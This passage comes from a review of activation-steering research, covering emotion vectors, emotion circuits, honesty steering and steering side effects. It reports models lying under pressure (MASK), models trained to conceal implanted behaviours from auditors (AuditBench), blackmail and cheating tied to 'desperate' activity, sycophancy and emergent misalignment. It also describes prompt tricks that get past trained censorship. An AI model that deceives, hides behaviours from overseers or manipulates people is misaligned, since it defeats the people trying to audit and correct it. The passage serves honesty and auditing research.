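| Add "calm" | 0% | 82% |
| Subtract "calm" | 66% | 91% |

*Gemotions* presents Gemma's three differences from the unsteered model as a causal effect, and they go in the expected directions, but chance could easily explain them all. With 100 runs, a rate of 86 per cent has a standard error of about 3.5 points. The high starting rate left little room for an increase but plenty for a decrease, and "calm" lowered the rate by only 4 points. Compressing the model to 4-bit precision to fit it on one consumer graphics card might also have affected steering.

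The third replication, *Replicating the Geometry of Emotion Representations in a Base Open-Weights Model* (Hollowell, 2026), tested whether emotion vectors depend on a model's training as an assistant. It used Gemma 2 27B before any such training, with new stories written by Claude. The valence correlation was 0.72. The arousal correlation was 0.67, about the same as in Claude, but it appeared only in late layers and with the full set of emotions, so Hollowell does not count arousal as replicated.

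These results support Sofroniew and colleagues' view that models learn emotion concepts mainly from human writing. In their own comparison, assistant training left Claude's pattern of emotions largely unchanged but made "brooding" and "gloomy" more active and "playful" and "enthusiastic" less active.

Hollowell's results also suggest that labelling vectors by the tokens that activate them most can mislead. At least 52 per cent of the vectors peaked on tokens that carry no concept of their own. When a text contained the emotion word itself, the peak fell on that word only 6.1 per cent of the time.

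### Emotion circuits

An emotion vector doesn't show which parts of the model produce the emotion. In *Do LLMs "Feel"?*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) looked for the neurons and attention heads that do. Attention heads are parallel units that move information between tokens. The researchers used Llama 3.2 3B and six emotions: anger, sadness, happiness, fear, surprise and disgust.

The researchers started with 480 short descriptions of everyday events, covering good, neutral and bad outcomes of the same situations. The model responded to each one six times, once per emotion, under instructions such as "Always reply in anger." For each event, the researchers subtracted the average activation over the six emotions from each emotion's activation, to remove the effect of the event. They then averaged over events to get a direction for each emotion at each layer.

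They scored each neuron by how far it pushes the residual stream along the emotion's direction:

contribution = g × (w · v)

Here g is how strongly the neuron fires, w is the vector it adds and v is the emotion direction. If a neuron fires at 2 and w · v is 0.3, it contributes 0.6. For attention heads, the researchers switched off one head at a time and measured how much the projection fell.

Switching off the top two or four neurons in each layer sharply reduced the projection, while switching off random neurons barely changed it. The researchers then built a circuit for each emotion from about 560 neurons and attention heads across the model, choosing more from the parts with the most influence on the final activation. Circuits for different emotions shared few neurons but many attention heads.

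To produce an emotion, Wang and colleagues removed the instruction and shifted the outputs of the circuit's components towards their usual values for that emotion. They compared this with ordinary steering and with instructing the model, using GPT-4o-mini to judge whether each reply had the right tone. They repeated the test on Qwen 2.5 7B, using twice the strength for the circuits.

| Method | Llama 3.2 3B, all emotions | Llama 3.2 3B, anger | Qwen 2.5 7B, all emotions | Qwen 2.5 7B, anger |
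|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction | 99.0% | 100% | 91.7% | 95.8% |
| Adding a vector | 91.2% | 93.3% | 32.5% | 0.6% |
| Circuit | 99.7% | 98.1% | 66.2% | 18.3% |

The circuits beat ordinary steering in both models. Compared with an instruction, they were less than a point better in Llama and far worse in Qwen. Steering Qwen worked more than 90 per cent of the time for happiness and surprise, but less than 5 per cent for the four negative emotions.

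Wang and colleagues suggest that Qwen's safety training makes it resist negative emotions. If so, it resists only steering, because it wrote angrily 95.8 per cent of the time when asked to. The layers or strength used for steering may instead have been wrong for Qwen.

The evidence for specific attention heads is also weak in Qwen. Switching off one random head per layer reduced the emotion score by 129 points on average, while switching off the top-ranked head reduced it by less for every emotion except surprise. So a drop in the score after switching off a chosen head doesn't show that the head specialises in emotion. The evidence for specific neurons is much stronger. Switching off the top two per layer reduced the score by between 71 and 200 points, compared with 0.3 for random neurons.

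### Whether the model feels anything

Sofroniew and colleagues say that Claude has "functional emotions", meaning that it expresses itself and behaves like a person under the influence of an emotion, and that internal representations of emotion concepts produce this behaviour. They say this does not imply subjective experience, and they leave open whether a language model could have it.

They also point out several differences from human emotion. The model has no body, so it has no racing heart or rush of hormones. Its vectors represent whichever emotion is relevant to the next words, whereas a person who gets terrible news stays sad while reading a cheerful sentence. The model also uses the same vectors for itself, the user and characters in a story, while people normally feel emotions only from their own point of view.

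The model's own reports don't settle the question either. When the researchers steered Claude at a strength of 0.5 and asked how it felt, it said it was "quite content" with "happy" added. With "angry" added, it said it was functioning properly and didn't know whether it had feelings. Steering can therefore change what the model says about its feelings, but the model may not mention anger even when a strong anger vector is added.

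Anthropic's *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (2026), a summary for general readers, argues that words such as "desperate" are still useful for predicting what a model will do. On this view, calling a model "desperate" describes a measurable pattern of activity that makes blackmail and cheating more likely, whether or not the model feels anything.

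## Steering honesty when a model has a reason to lie

A model lies if it names the wrong capital of a country despite knowing the right one. If it never learned the right one, it has made a mistake, and honesty steering can't supply the missing fact. Most honesty experiments so far, including the 2023 TruthfulQA tests, measured only whether answers were true, so their results can't distinguish lies from mistakes. In newer tests, researchers try to establish what a model believes and then give it a reason to say something else. Steering has had conflicting results on these tests. Other methods were more effective in two comparisons, but steering cut lying on a standard benchmark by more than half in an April 2026 study.

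### Honesty and accuracy

Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *The MASK Benchmark*, define a lie as a statement that differs from what the speaker believes, made so that somebody will accept it as true. Honesty compares the statement with the belief, and accuracy compares the belief with the facts. One of the benchmark's examples concerns the US poverty rate in 2020, which was 11.4 per cent. Four imaginary models show the possible combinations:

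| Belief | Statement | Accurate? | Honest? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11.4% | 11.4% | Yes | Yes |
| 11.4% | 4% | Yes | No |
| 4% | 4% | No | Yes |
| 4% | 11.4% | No | No |

The last model tries to lie but happens to say something true. A test that only checked statements against the facts would pass it and fail the honest but mistaken model above it.

Across 27 models, Ren and colleagues found that accuracy rose with the amount of computation used in training (a rank correlation of 0.87), while honesty under pressure fell (−0.60). A rising score on a test of factual knowledge is therefore no evidence of rising honesty. The negative correlation doesn't show that scale itself makes models lie, because Ren and colleagues attribute the differences in honesty mainly to design decisions and fine-tuning.

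### How MASK tests for lies

MASK has 1,500 examples, 500 of them private so that researchers can check for overfitting. Each has a human-written pressure prompt in which honesty conflicts with another goal. For instance, the model might have to write a press statement for an organisation that the truth would embarrass.

The researchers give the model the pressure prompt and record its answer. Separately, they ask it about the same fact three times in neutral terms, and add two indirect questions if the fact has a yes-or-no answer. An LLM judge converts every answer into a value, such as "11.4%" or "above 5%", and a program compares the values. If the neutral answers agree but the answer under pressure contradicts them, the model has lied. If the neutral answers are inconsistent, the researchers record that the model has no belief.

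The prompts avoid phrases like "new evidence suggests", because these could give a model a legitimate reason to change its answer. They also avoid obvious fiction and stock names such as John Doe, which could suggest that nobody will be deceived. The benchmark relies on situations in which a false answer would plausibly mislead somebody, rather than checking each answer for intent to deceive.

The honesty score is 100 per cent minus the percentage of examples with a lie. The benchmark doesn't count evasive answers or lies of omission, so a model that dodged every question would score 100 per cent. The researchers also labelled 150 examples by hand, and their labels matched the automatic ones 86.4 per cent of the time.

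Ren and colleagues tested 30 leading models of early 2025. None was explicitly honest in more than 46 per cent of cases, and the lie rates they listed for ten of the models ranged from 27 per cent for Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 63 per cent for Grok 2. They also found that representation engineering made models somewhat more honest. Góral and colleagues' bell-curve steering later did the same.

### Evidence of what a model believes

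In MASK, the pressure to lie comes from the prompt, so researchers can remove that prompt and infer the model's belief from consistent answers. Many other tests use models that researchers have trained to lie, called model organisms. That training may have changed what the model believes as well as what it says.

Suppose researchers train a model to claim the sky is green. It is lying only if it still believes the sky is blue. It may instead have come to believe the sky is green, or have learned the reply as a reflex. *Did you lie?*, a post that credits this example to earlier work, surveyed seven families of trained models and found only limited evidence, for most of them, that the models believed their supposed lies were false. The models' builders had mostly checked only for the behaviour, often because they intended the models for other kinds of test.

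In the accompanying paper, *Did you lie?*, Cooney, Africa and Irving argue that this makes both the good and the bad results of earlier lie detectors hard to interpret. They built 13 models whose hidden beliefs they could verify in the models' written reasoning. The same problem affects steering. If a model sincerely believes that the sky is green, an honesty vector should not change its answer, and a researcher would wrongly record a failure.

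Smith and Chughtai (2025) point out that many of the difficulties with detecting deception from a model's activations also apply to a purely behavioural test, asking the model "did you just lie?"

### Anthropic's comparison of 32 dishonest models

In November 2025, Anthropic's *Alignment Science Blog* published a comparison of techniques for making dishonest models honest and detecting their lies. The comparison covered 32 model organisms. *Evaluating Honesty and Lie Detection in AI Models*, a short summary of the work, describes five test settings in which models say things they believe are false.

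The best single technique was fine-tuning on general examples of honesty unrelated to the test settings. In these examples, a prompt encourages deception and the model answers honestly anyway. According to *AI safety at the frontier paper highlights of November 2025*, this raised the average honesty rate from 27 to 52 per cent. Adding certain prompts to the fine-tuned models raised it to 65 per cent. The last 13 points needed the prompts, although some accounts credit the whole increase to fine-tuning.

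Honesty steering vectors did worse than simple prompting and fine-tuning. Several other techniques that use a model's internals or add noise to them also did worse.

The researchers also asked the models to classify their own statements as true or false, which gave a detection score of 0.82 on the same scale as in *AXBENCH*, where guessing gives 0.5. With a model fine-tuned for honesty as the classifier, the score rose to 0.88. These results suggest that many of the models still had access to the truth, which partly addresses the concern about their beliefs. They don't show this for each of the 32 models, so some of the remaining dishonesty may be sincere error that no honesty technique could fix.

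### Models trained to censor

*Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (Casademunt, Cywiński et al., 2026) uses existing dishonest models instead of building new ones. Chinese developers train their open models to censor subjects such as the 1989 Tiananmen Square protests and the treatment of Uyghurs. The models often refuse to discuss these subjects or make false claims about them, but they sometimes answer correctly, which suggests that they contain more knowledge than their usual answers show.

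The researchers generated 960 questions on 12 censored subjects and kept the 100 that Qwen3 32B answered least accurately. They used 10 of these to tune their techniques and the other 90 for the final test. For each question they collected facts from GPT-4.1-mini, an uncensored model, and had another model verify them, for a total of more than 1,500 facts. A judge scored the censored models' answers by how many of the facts each answer mentioned or contradicted.

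The researchers tried two honesty vectors for steering. One came from a single contrast pair, which had been effective in Anthropic's earlier comparison. Both halves of the pair prompt the model to deceive, but in one half the model then admits that it means to, and in the other it denies this. The second vector was a difference of means over 306 contrast pairs from Zou and colleagues' honesty data. The two vectors performed about equally well. The researchers tuned the strength on the 10 practice questions but tried only two layers, at 50 and 75 per cent of the model's depth.

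Nearly every technique improved on the unmodified models, but steering was not among the best. Three others were the most reliable:

- Giving the model text to continue without the usual chat format. In the version that worked best, the text shows a "Chinese AI" refusing to answer and then begins a reply from an "Unbiased AI".
- Putting 16 questions and truthful answers, all on unrelated subjects, before the real question.
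- Fine-tuning on general honesty data adapted from Anthropic's comparison.

Fine-tuning Qwen3 VL 8B Thinking, the smaller of the two main models, raised the share of facts the researchers could recover in ten answers per question from 26 to 73 per cent. The fine-tuning data did not cover the censored subjects, so the model must already have contained the additional facts. No technique eliminated false answers, but the first two also worked on three much larger models, including DeepSeek-R1. The researchers did not try steering on those models because of their size.

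Some of these methods may work by disrupting the censorship instead of making the model more honest. Random chat examples in the prompt and fine-tuning on an ordinary set of instructions also made answers more truthful. The difference may not matter to an auditor who only wants the facts, but it matters a great deal to a developer who wants a model that doesn't lie on other subjects.

The scoring also has the problem that MASK was designed to avoid, because an answer loses points for every fact it leaves out, whether the model is hiding the fact or never learned it. The evidence that the models did learn the facts they leave out is strong overall but weaker for any single fact. Part of that evidence comes from lie detection. When Casademunt and colleagues showed a censored model its own answer as if another model had written it, the censored model judged the answer's truth almost as well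 as GPT-4.1-mini did.

A classifier trained on the 306 pairs also detected false answers about censored subjects, although the pairs contain only statements like "The world's largest mammal is the blue whale." The same pairs gave a useful detector but only a mediocre steering vector, a result similar to that of the linear probe in *AXBENCH*.

### Fifty scenarios and a boundary

A month later, in April 2026, Herbster and colleagues argued that steering had looked weak in results like this because researchers had used poor contrast data and the wrong layers. Their data consist of 50 scenarios in which a model must report on its own failure. In one, the user asks about a code review in which, according to the prompt, the model missed a security flaw. The honest and dishonest prompts are identical except for a final instruction to report truthfully or to deflect.

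The model writes its own reply to each version, and the researchers average its activations over the reply. They then train a logistic regression classifier to tell the honest averages from the dishonest ones:

P(honest) = 1 / (1 + e^−(w · h + b))

Training sets the weights w and the offset b. Dividing w by its length gives a direction v of length 1. The classifier also provides a boundary, the projection at which it considers honesty and dishonesty equally likely:

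m = −b / ‖w‖

The researchers used a logistic regression classifier here mainly because its boundary lets them leave tokens alone if they already look honest. The choice is surprising because directions from logistic regression steered poorly in two earlier tests. But for honesty in Llama 3.3 70B, the direction was close to the ordinary difference of means, with an average cosine similarity of 0.94 across layers (1 would mean identical directions). In Qwen3.6 27B the similarity was only 0.80.

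They compared three operations. In these formulas, p is a token's projection onto v, μ⁺ and μ⁻ are the average projections of the honest and dishonest replies, and σ⁺ is the standard deviation of the honest replies' projections.

Fixed vector, for every token: h′ = h + α(μ⁺ − μ⁻)v

Target, only if p < m: h′ = h + (μ⁺ + ασ⁺ − p)v

Mirror, only if p < m: h′ = h + 2α(m − p)v

The target method moves every dishonest-looking token to the same projection. The mirror method with α = 1 reflects each token across the boundary, so it ends up as far above the boundary as it was below it. A larger α pushes it further.

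Suppose an activation has two numbers and training gives w = (3, 4) and b = −20. The length of w is 5, so v = (0.6, 0.8) and m = 4. Let the dishonest average be 2, the honest average 6 and the standard deviation 1. The activation (1, 0.5) has a projection of 1, well below the boundary. The mirror method with α = 1 adds 2 × (4 − 1) = 6 units of v. The result is (4.6, 5.3), which has a projection of 7.

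The table shows the new projection for this token and two others. The classifier gives a token a 27 per cent chance of being honest if its projection is 3.8, and a chance of more than 99 per cent if its projection is 5. The last three rows use the strengths that the researchers chose for honesty in Llama.

| Operation | 1 becomes | 3.8 becomes | 5 becomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed vector, α = 1 | 5 | 7.8 | 9 |
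| Target, α = 1 | 7 | 7 | 5 |
| Mirror, α = 1 | 7 | 4.2 | 5 |
| Fixed vector, α = 4 | 17 | 19.8 | 21 |
| Target, α = 36 | 42 | 42 | 5 |
| Mirror, α = 4 | 25 | 5.4 | 5 |

At the strengths used in practice, all three methods push some tokens far beyond the honest average of 6. An α of 36 is less extreme than it sounds, because the standard deviation is calculated from whole replies, which vary less than single tokens. But the target method changes abruptly at the threshold, moving a token at 3.99 to 42 while leaving one at 4.01 unchanged. The mirror method, by contrast, barely moves tokens close to the threshold.

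### Lies from prompts, games and training

Herbster and colleagues took one honesty vector from layer 26 of 80 in the ordinary Llama 3.3 70B and tested it on several kinds of dishonesty.

Without steering, the honesty score on MASK was 53.6 per cent. It rose to 81.2 per cent with the target method, 77.1 with the fixed vector and 75.5 with the mirror method. The gains were largest when the model lied about facts it knew or facts given in the prompt, and smaller when it had to make up statistics.

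Some of this gain could be evasion, since MASK's standard score treats evasive answers like honest ones. The researchers' own test of 112 new self-report scenarios is stricter, because its judge penalises a model for leaving out what it should disclose. The steered model scored 62 to 77 on that test, which mostly means partial disclosure on the judge's scale. Steering therefore did more than make the model evasive, but it often didn't produce a full confession.

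The effect also lasted through longer conversations. The model played someone responsible for a failure or scandal, such as Volkswagen's cheating on emissions tests. A simulated user asked about a different hidden detail in each of five turns. All three methods kept honesty close to the level of a model told to be honest, although the fixed vector made the model repeat itself more.

In the game *Among Us*, impostors hide among crewmates and have to lie about who they are to win. Language models played every character, and the researchers steered only the two impostors. The crewmates' win rate rose from 49 to 95 per cent with the target method and to 80 per cent with the mirror method. Unlike in MASK, nobody had instructed the impostors to tell any particular lie.

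But steering could also help the crewmates by making the impostors play badly. Herbster and colleagues left out the fixed vector for this reason, and argue that the other two methods do no measurable harm to the model's abilities. However, they measured such harm from the target method, as described below. The mirror method's 80 per cent is therefore better evidence of honesty than the target method's 95 per cent.

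AuditBench tests whether an investigator can discover what a model is hiding. Anthropic describes it as a set of 56 models with implanted hidden behaviours. The developers also trained the models not to confess to these behaviours. An AI agent questions each model and can use various tools, including steering. With the new vector, the agent discovered the hidden behaviour in 83 to 91 per cent of cases, across two groups of models and both boundary methods. This was about double its success rate without steering, which was 42 to 44 per cent. With the benchmark's original honesty vector, the rate was lower than without steering, at 35 to 39 per cent.

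The last test involved emergent misalignment. The researchers fine-tuned Llama on risky financial advice and then steered it with the vector from the original model.

| | Original model | After bad fine-tuning | Fine-tuned, target method | Fine-tuned, mirror method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MASK honesty | 56.3% | 46.2% | 79.4% | 74.6% |
| Misaligned answers | 0% | 40.7% | 24.2% | 20.8% |

Steering made the damaged model more honest than the unsteered original, but removed only about half of the misaligned answers. This makes sense if the fine-tuning changed more than honesty, because an answer can be honest and still express an intent to do harm. In OpenAI's study of emergent misalignment, by contrast, training on a few hundred good examples nearly eliminated the misbehaviour.

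Because a vector from the original model also works on a fine-tuned copy, a developer could find an honesty direction in a model they trust and use it to check later versions they don't trust. The result shows that the old and new directions overlap substantially, which is a weaker claim than Herbster and colleagues' conclusion that fine-tuning did not rotate the honesty direction. Even if the direction had turned by 45 degrees, a push of 10 along the old one would still move the activations by about 7 along the new one, which could be enough for the vector to work. The fine-tuning was also narrow, and may have changed the model less than the long training that developers carry out before a release.

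### The cost in ordinary answers

Steering improved honesty but reduced performance on other tasks. The researchers measured these losses with MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, and AlpacaEval, in which a judge compares answers to everyday instructions. Here the judge compared the steered model's answers with the unsteered model's, so a win rate of 0.50 would mean that steering did no harm.

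| Llama 3.3 70B | MASK honesty | AlpacaEval win rate | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 53.6% | 0.50 | 82.2% |
| Fixed vector | 77.1% | about 0.09 | about 69% |
| Target | 81.2% | about 0.09 | 65.8% |
| Mirror | 75.5% | about 0.42 | 78.9% |

The judge preferred the unsteered answer to one steered with the fixed vector or the target method about ten times out of eleven. Developers would be unlikely to use either method in a product, however honest its answers were.

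The target method was supposed to prevent this by leaving honest tokens unchanged. It failed because the classifier was trained only on honest and dishonest reports about failures. Tokens in a recipe or a chemistry question are neither, and in Llama many of them fall near or below the boundary. The target method treats them as dishonest and moves them to its distant target. The mirror method makes only a small change to tokens just below the boundary, so it does much less damage.

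The problem depends on the model and the trait. The target method preserved ability when it steered Llama towards compassion and Qwen3.6 27B towards honesty. But in Qwen, the boundary methods were also less effective than the fixed vector. On the self-report scenarios, the fixed vector raised Qwen's honesty from 31 to 80, while the target method raised it to 66 and the mirror method to 54. Choosing the gentlest steering method may mean accepting more dishonesty. An honest prompt without steering scored 94.

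None of the three methods noticeably slowed the model down. It took about 61 milliseconds per token with or without steering.

### Why the studies disagree

Herbster and colleagues calculate that their best method reduced dishonesty on MASK by 60 per cent, against 15 per cent for steering in Anthropic's comparison. They attribute much of the gap to better contrast data and a search over every layer.

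Two of their results support this. The fixed vector reached 77.1 per cent on MASK with an operation that other researchers have used for years, so the boundary can't be the main reason for the improvement. On AuditBench, the new vector succeeded on the same models where an older honesty vector had failed, so the choice of models can't explain that difference. But the new tool differed from the old one in both its data and its operation, and the experiment doesn't show how much each contributed.

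Layer choice is a plausible explanation for Llama, where honesty peaked sharply at about a third of the model's depth. A researcher who tried only 50 and 75 per cent would have missed the peak. This explanation is less convincing for the censored models. The best layer in Qwen3.6 27B was 32 of 64, and Casademunt and colleagues did try the halfway point in the closely related Qwen3 32B, although the best layer could differ between the two models.

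The data used to build the vector may matter more. A vector built from 50 scenarios about hiding one's own failures should work well in a test where a model hides its failures, and in an audit that aims to get a confession. The contrast pairs in the censorship study were either a single admission of deceptive intent or statements about topics such as whales. Nobody has tested whether a vector built from the 50 scenarios would do better on questions about Tiananmen Square.

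The lies also differ in where they come from. In MASK and the self-report scenarios, the reason to lie is in the prompt. Steering the prompt's tokens can weaken that reason before the model begins to answer, which may be why steering the answer alone worked much less well. A question about Tiananmen Square contains no instruction to lie, because the developers trained the censorship into the weights, so there is less in the prompt for steering to weaken. AuditBench is the main evidence against this explanation, since its models also learned their secrecy in training and the new vector still worked.

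Finally, Herbster and colleagues compared steering only with no steering, not with fine-tuning, which did best in the earlier comparison. In Anthropic's tests, fine-tuning raised honesty from 27 to 52 per cent, reducing dishonesty by about a third. With added prompts, honesty reached 65 per cent, a reduction in dishonesty of about half. Steering's 60 per cent reduction on MASK is larger, but it comes from a different model and an easier starting point, so we can't tell from these figures which method is stronger.

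A direct test would try the 50-scenario vector at every layer of Qwen3 32B, compare it with honesty fine-tuning and the 16-example prompt on the 90 censored questions, and also measure the quality of ordinary answers. If the vector still did worse than the other methods, the disagreement between studies would come mostly from the kind of lie tested, but if it did as well, the earlier studies had tested steering with the wrong data.

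## Measuring damage to ability and other behaviour

The honesty vectors that reduced lying on MASK made Llama worse at ordinary tasks, and adding calm to Claude made it more sycophantic. Such side effects are normal. A test described below covered 67 behaviours, and steering one of them changed 22 to 33 others on average, depending on the model. Some side effects follow directly from the geometry of the vectors, but others are harder to foresee because they arise only in later layers.

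### Overlapping directions

As with happiness and politeness in the first section, steering along one direction also moves the projection onto any direction that overlaps with it. If v is the steering vector and u is another trait's direction, both of length 1, the new projection onto u is

(h + αv) · u = h · u + α(v · u)

so it changes by α times the overlap, v · u.

Suppose the direction for warmth is v = (1, 0) and the direction for sycophancy is u = (0.6, 0.8). Their overlap (dot product) is 0.6. Adding 5 units of warmth to the activation (2, 1) gives (7, 1). This raises the projection onto the sycophancy direction by 5 × 0.6 = 3, from 2 to 5.

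One fix is to remove the overlap before steering. Subtracting 0.6u from v leaves (0.64, −0.48), which becomes (0.8, −0.6) when scaled back to length 1. Adding 5 units of this vector gives (6, −2). Sycophancy stays at 2, but warmth rises by only 4. This gain shrinks as the overlap grows, and at an overlap of 0.95 it would be only about 1.6.

*Activation-Space Personality Steering* (2025) reports that forcing all its personality directions to be at right angles to one another made steering much less effective. *Orthogonal and Parametrized Multi-Attribute Steering of LLMs* (2026) reports that removing overlaps helped when steering several traits but did not eliminate interference. Even after the correction for warmth and sycophancy, hardly any of its training examples registered as warm but not sycophantic. Adjusting the directions can't make up for missing examples, so a researcher with this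 problem probably needs to write examples of warm disagreement.

Overlap between vectors can also overstate the side effects of steering. In *PERSONA* (2026), the vectors for "nervous" and "careless" had a correlation of 0.60. Steering towards nervousness made the model more careless, but carelessness rose only 18 per cent as much as nervousness.

### Side effects without overlap

The formula covers only the layer where the researcher adds the vector. Later layers process the changed activation and can turn a change in one trait into a change in another.

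Suppose that warmth is (1, 0) and sycophancy is (0, 1), so the directions don't overlap. When the first number in an activation exceeds 4, a neuron in a later layer fires and adds the excess to the second number. It doesn't fire on (2, 1). If we add 5 units of warmth, the activation becomes (7, 1), and the neuron adds 3 units of sycophancy to give (7, 4). Sycophancy rises by as much as it did when the directions overlapped. Adding only 2 units of warmth would have no side effect, because the first number wouldn't exceed 4. Adding sycophancy wouldn't increase warmth, because the neuron doesn't respond to the second number.

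For small pushes, Duan (2026), in *Pre-Intervention Prediction of Sparse Autoencoder Steering Side Effects*, uses an approximation equivalent to

change in the later trait ≈ α(v · s)

where s lists how quickly the later trait rises as each number in the earlier activation increases. What matters is the overlap between v and s, and s can be very different from the trait's own direction. It also depends on the activation. In the example, s is (0, 1) before steering and (1, 1) once the neuron is firing, so a calculation based on the unsteered model would miss the side effect.

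This seems to happen in real models. *Behavioral Steering in a 35B MoE Language Model via SAE-Decoded Probe Vectors* (2026) steered five traits of an AI agent, including autonomy, persistence and deference. The largest cosine similarity between any two steering vectors was 0.086, yet steering one trait affected the others. The paper attributes this to several different vectors pushing the model towards the same pattern of behaviour.

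Choosing another layer won't necessarily help, because the choice of layer determines which traits interfere. *ORBIT* (2026) found that the same two vectors could be nearly at right angles at one layer and strongly opposed at another. *Controllable and explainable personality sliders for LLMs at inference time* (2026) points out that steering several traits at different layers can also fail, because the first push can leave the vectors applied at later layers out of date. Zou and colleagues recalculated their contrast vectors layer by layer for the same reason.

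### Anthropic's test on social bias

Anthropic's *Evaluating feature steering* (2024) was an early attempt to measure side effects systematically. A few months after the Golden Gate Bridge demonstration, the researchers took 29 sparse features related to social bias and political ideology from the same model, Claude 3 Sonnet. They steered with each feature at strengths from −20 to 20 and ran every test on every feature.

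The researchers measured ability with MMLU and PubMedQA, a test of medical knowledge. Steering strengths between −5 and 5 did little damage, but accuracy fell sharply outside that range. They were surprised that the range was the same for all 29 features.

Within this range, they measured bias with BBQ, a set of questions that invite stereotyped answers about age, gender, disability and other characteristics. Increasing the strength of a feature labelled "gender bias awareness" from −5 to 5 raised the gender bias score by 10 per cent. It also raised the age bias score by 13 per cent, although the feature isn't necessarily active on text about age.

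The results on the political questions were similar. Over the same range, a feature for anti-abortion views raised the share of anti-abortion answers by 50 points, as expected from its label. But it also raised the share of anti-immigration answers by 21.6 points, while a feature specifically about immigration changed that share by only 3.9 points.

Some side effects were beneficial. Raising a feature for "multiple perspectives and balance" to 5 lowered the age bias score by 17 per cent and the disability bias score by 7 per cent, while accuracy on BBQ stayed about the same. A similar feature for neutrality also reduced bias in all nine categories but slightly lowered accuracy.

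The study covered 29 features out of millions and used only multiple-choice questions, with ten sampled answers to each, so small differences could be noise. A preliminary comparison found that prompting and steering had comparable side effects on the abortion and immigration questions. Side effects are therefore a reason to test an intervention, but they don't by themselves justify choosing a prompt over steering.

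*Steering Language Model Refusal with Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) reports that feature steering also lowered the factual recall and reasoning scores of Phi-3 Mini, a small open model. The model didn't refuse any of the benchmark questions, so extra refusals can't explain the lower scores.

### SteeringSafety

*SteeringSafety* (Siu, Crispino and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark first released in 2025 as SteeringControl, compares the side effects of different steering methods. It uses 18 datasets to cover nine areas: refusals, two kinds of bias, two kinds of hallucination, social behaviour, reasoning, truthfulness, and moral and political judgement. Social behaviour includes sycophancy, favouring particular brands, claiming human traits, and trying to keep the user talking.

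The researchers steered five of the nine areas and measured all nine. Their main models were Gemma 2 2B, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B. Two of their five methods use a difference of means. One removes the projection onto it, and the other sets that projection to a baseline. The remaining three methods each add a vector, computed from multiple-choice contrast pairs, principal components or linear artificial tomography.

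They summarise side effects with a measure they call entanglement:

entanglement = √(average of (steered score − unsteered score)²)

Entanglement is the root-mean-square change in score across all the datasets outside the steered area. If four scores change by 0, 0, 2 and −20 points, entanglement is about 10 points, although the average absolute change is 5.5. Squaring gives extra weight to a single large shift, which is useful for a safety test. It also makes improvements count the same as damage, so a high value doesn't always mean the model got worse.

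Social behaviour and moral and political judgement changed the most, whichever area the researchers steered. Their entanglement exceeded 10 per cent in Llama and was about 5 per cent in the other two models. In the worst case, a score for social behaviour fell by 76 per cent. Entanglement for reasoning stayed below 2 per cent throughout, so a developer who tested only reasoning would have missed nearly all of these changes.

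Sample sizes may explain part of the difference. Each social behaviour has only about 110 test prompts, compared with 448 and 500 for the two main reasoning tests. A score near 50 per cent on 110 prompts has a standard error of almost 5 points, and random changes in either direction increase measured entanglement. Using the same prompts before and after steering reduces this noise, but the 5 per cent figures are still less certain than those for Llama.

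Side effects also varied between models. Steering to reduce hallucinations shifted Gemma's political answers up to 28 per cent to the left and Llama's up to 25 per cent to the right. Steering to reduce bias closed less than a fifth of the gap to a perfect score but changed hallucination rates unpredictably in Gemma and Qwen. Steering can also weaken a model's refusals, even when researchers are trying to change something else.

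The side effects also depended on the method used to find the vector. Siu and colleagues used two of the methods to try to stop Llama from inventing facts. The vector from principal components also reduced how often the model contradicted a text it had been given, while the vector from multiple-choice pairs increased it. The measured side effects of one "hallucination vector" are therefore a poor guide to those of another.

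Two safeguards helped. The first rejected any setting that changed the model's next-token probabilities too much on ordinary instructions. Without this filter, entanglement often more than doubled for refusals and hallucinations. The second applied steering only when the prompt's activations resembled those of the prompts it was meant for. This usually gave a better balance of intended and unintended effects, but it failed for bias because the bias questions were too similar to ordinary instructions.

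The models had to answer in at most 64 tokens without reasoning first, so the results may not carry over to longer answers. Siu and colleagues suggest that superposition may cause the entanglement, but their experiments did not test this.

### Predicting side effects before steering

Measuring every side effect takes a lot of work, so researchers have tried to predict them from the unsteered model. In June 2026, Duan tried this with 300 sparse features from each of four models. The predictors included how closely other directions in the dictionary surround a feature's direction, how often the feature is active alongside others, and how strongly its direction affects the next word.

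Duan defined a clean feature by two measurements. Consistency is how similar the feature's effect on the next-token scores is across texts, with a maximum of 1. Disturbance is the number of later features that change noticeably, divided by the size of the effect on the output. Duan fitted a simple regression to some of the features, used it to choose likely clean and likely messy features from the rest, and steered with both groups on new texts.

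| Model | Consistency: predicted clean | Consistency: predicted messy | Disturbance: predicted clean | Disturbance: predicted messy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 0.610 | 0.538 | 3.49 | 4.01 |
| Pythia 70M | 0.879 | 0.803 | 0.68 | 0.71 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.174 | 0.214 | 0.43 | 0.45 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.220 | 0.212 | 0.21 | 0.28 |

Both differences were statistically significant only in GPT-2 small, the oldest model. In Pythia only consistency improved, and in Gemma and Llama only disturbance fell. The reduction in Llama, about a quarter, would be useful. But even Llama's clean features had a consistency of only 0.22, so they still pushed the output in very different directions on different texts.

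The best predictor also differed between models, so a developer would need to steer with a sample of features and fit a new regression for each model. Duan used one steering strength in the main experiments and counted changes in other features rather than in behaviour, so a feature could score well and still make the model more sycophantic.

Ong, Sim and colleagues (2026) measured behaviour directly in *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering*. Their tables, published in August, show how steering each behaviour affects 67 behaviours, such as thoroughness, empathy and taking the initiative, in Gemma 3 4B, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B. An LLM judge scored about 128,000 answers per model, nearly always on a scale from 1 to 4.

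Between 33 and 50 per cent of the tested pairs showed a significant side effect, with a median size of 0.20 to 0.25 points. A single pattern accounted for about 64 per cent of the variation in each table. Steering tended to make answers either more elaborate, with more explanation and initiative, or terser. Differences in length alone explained at most 19 per cent of the side effects.

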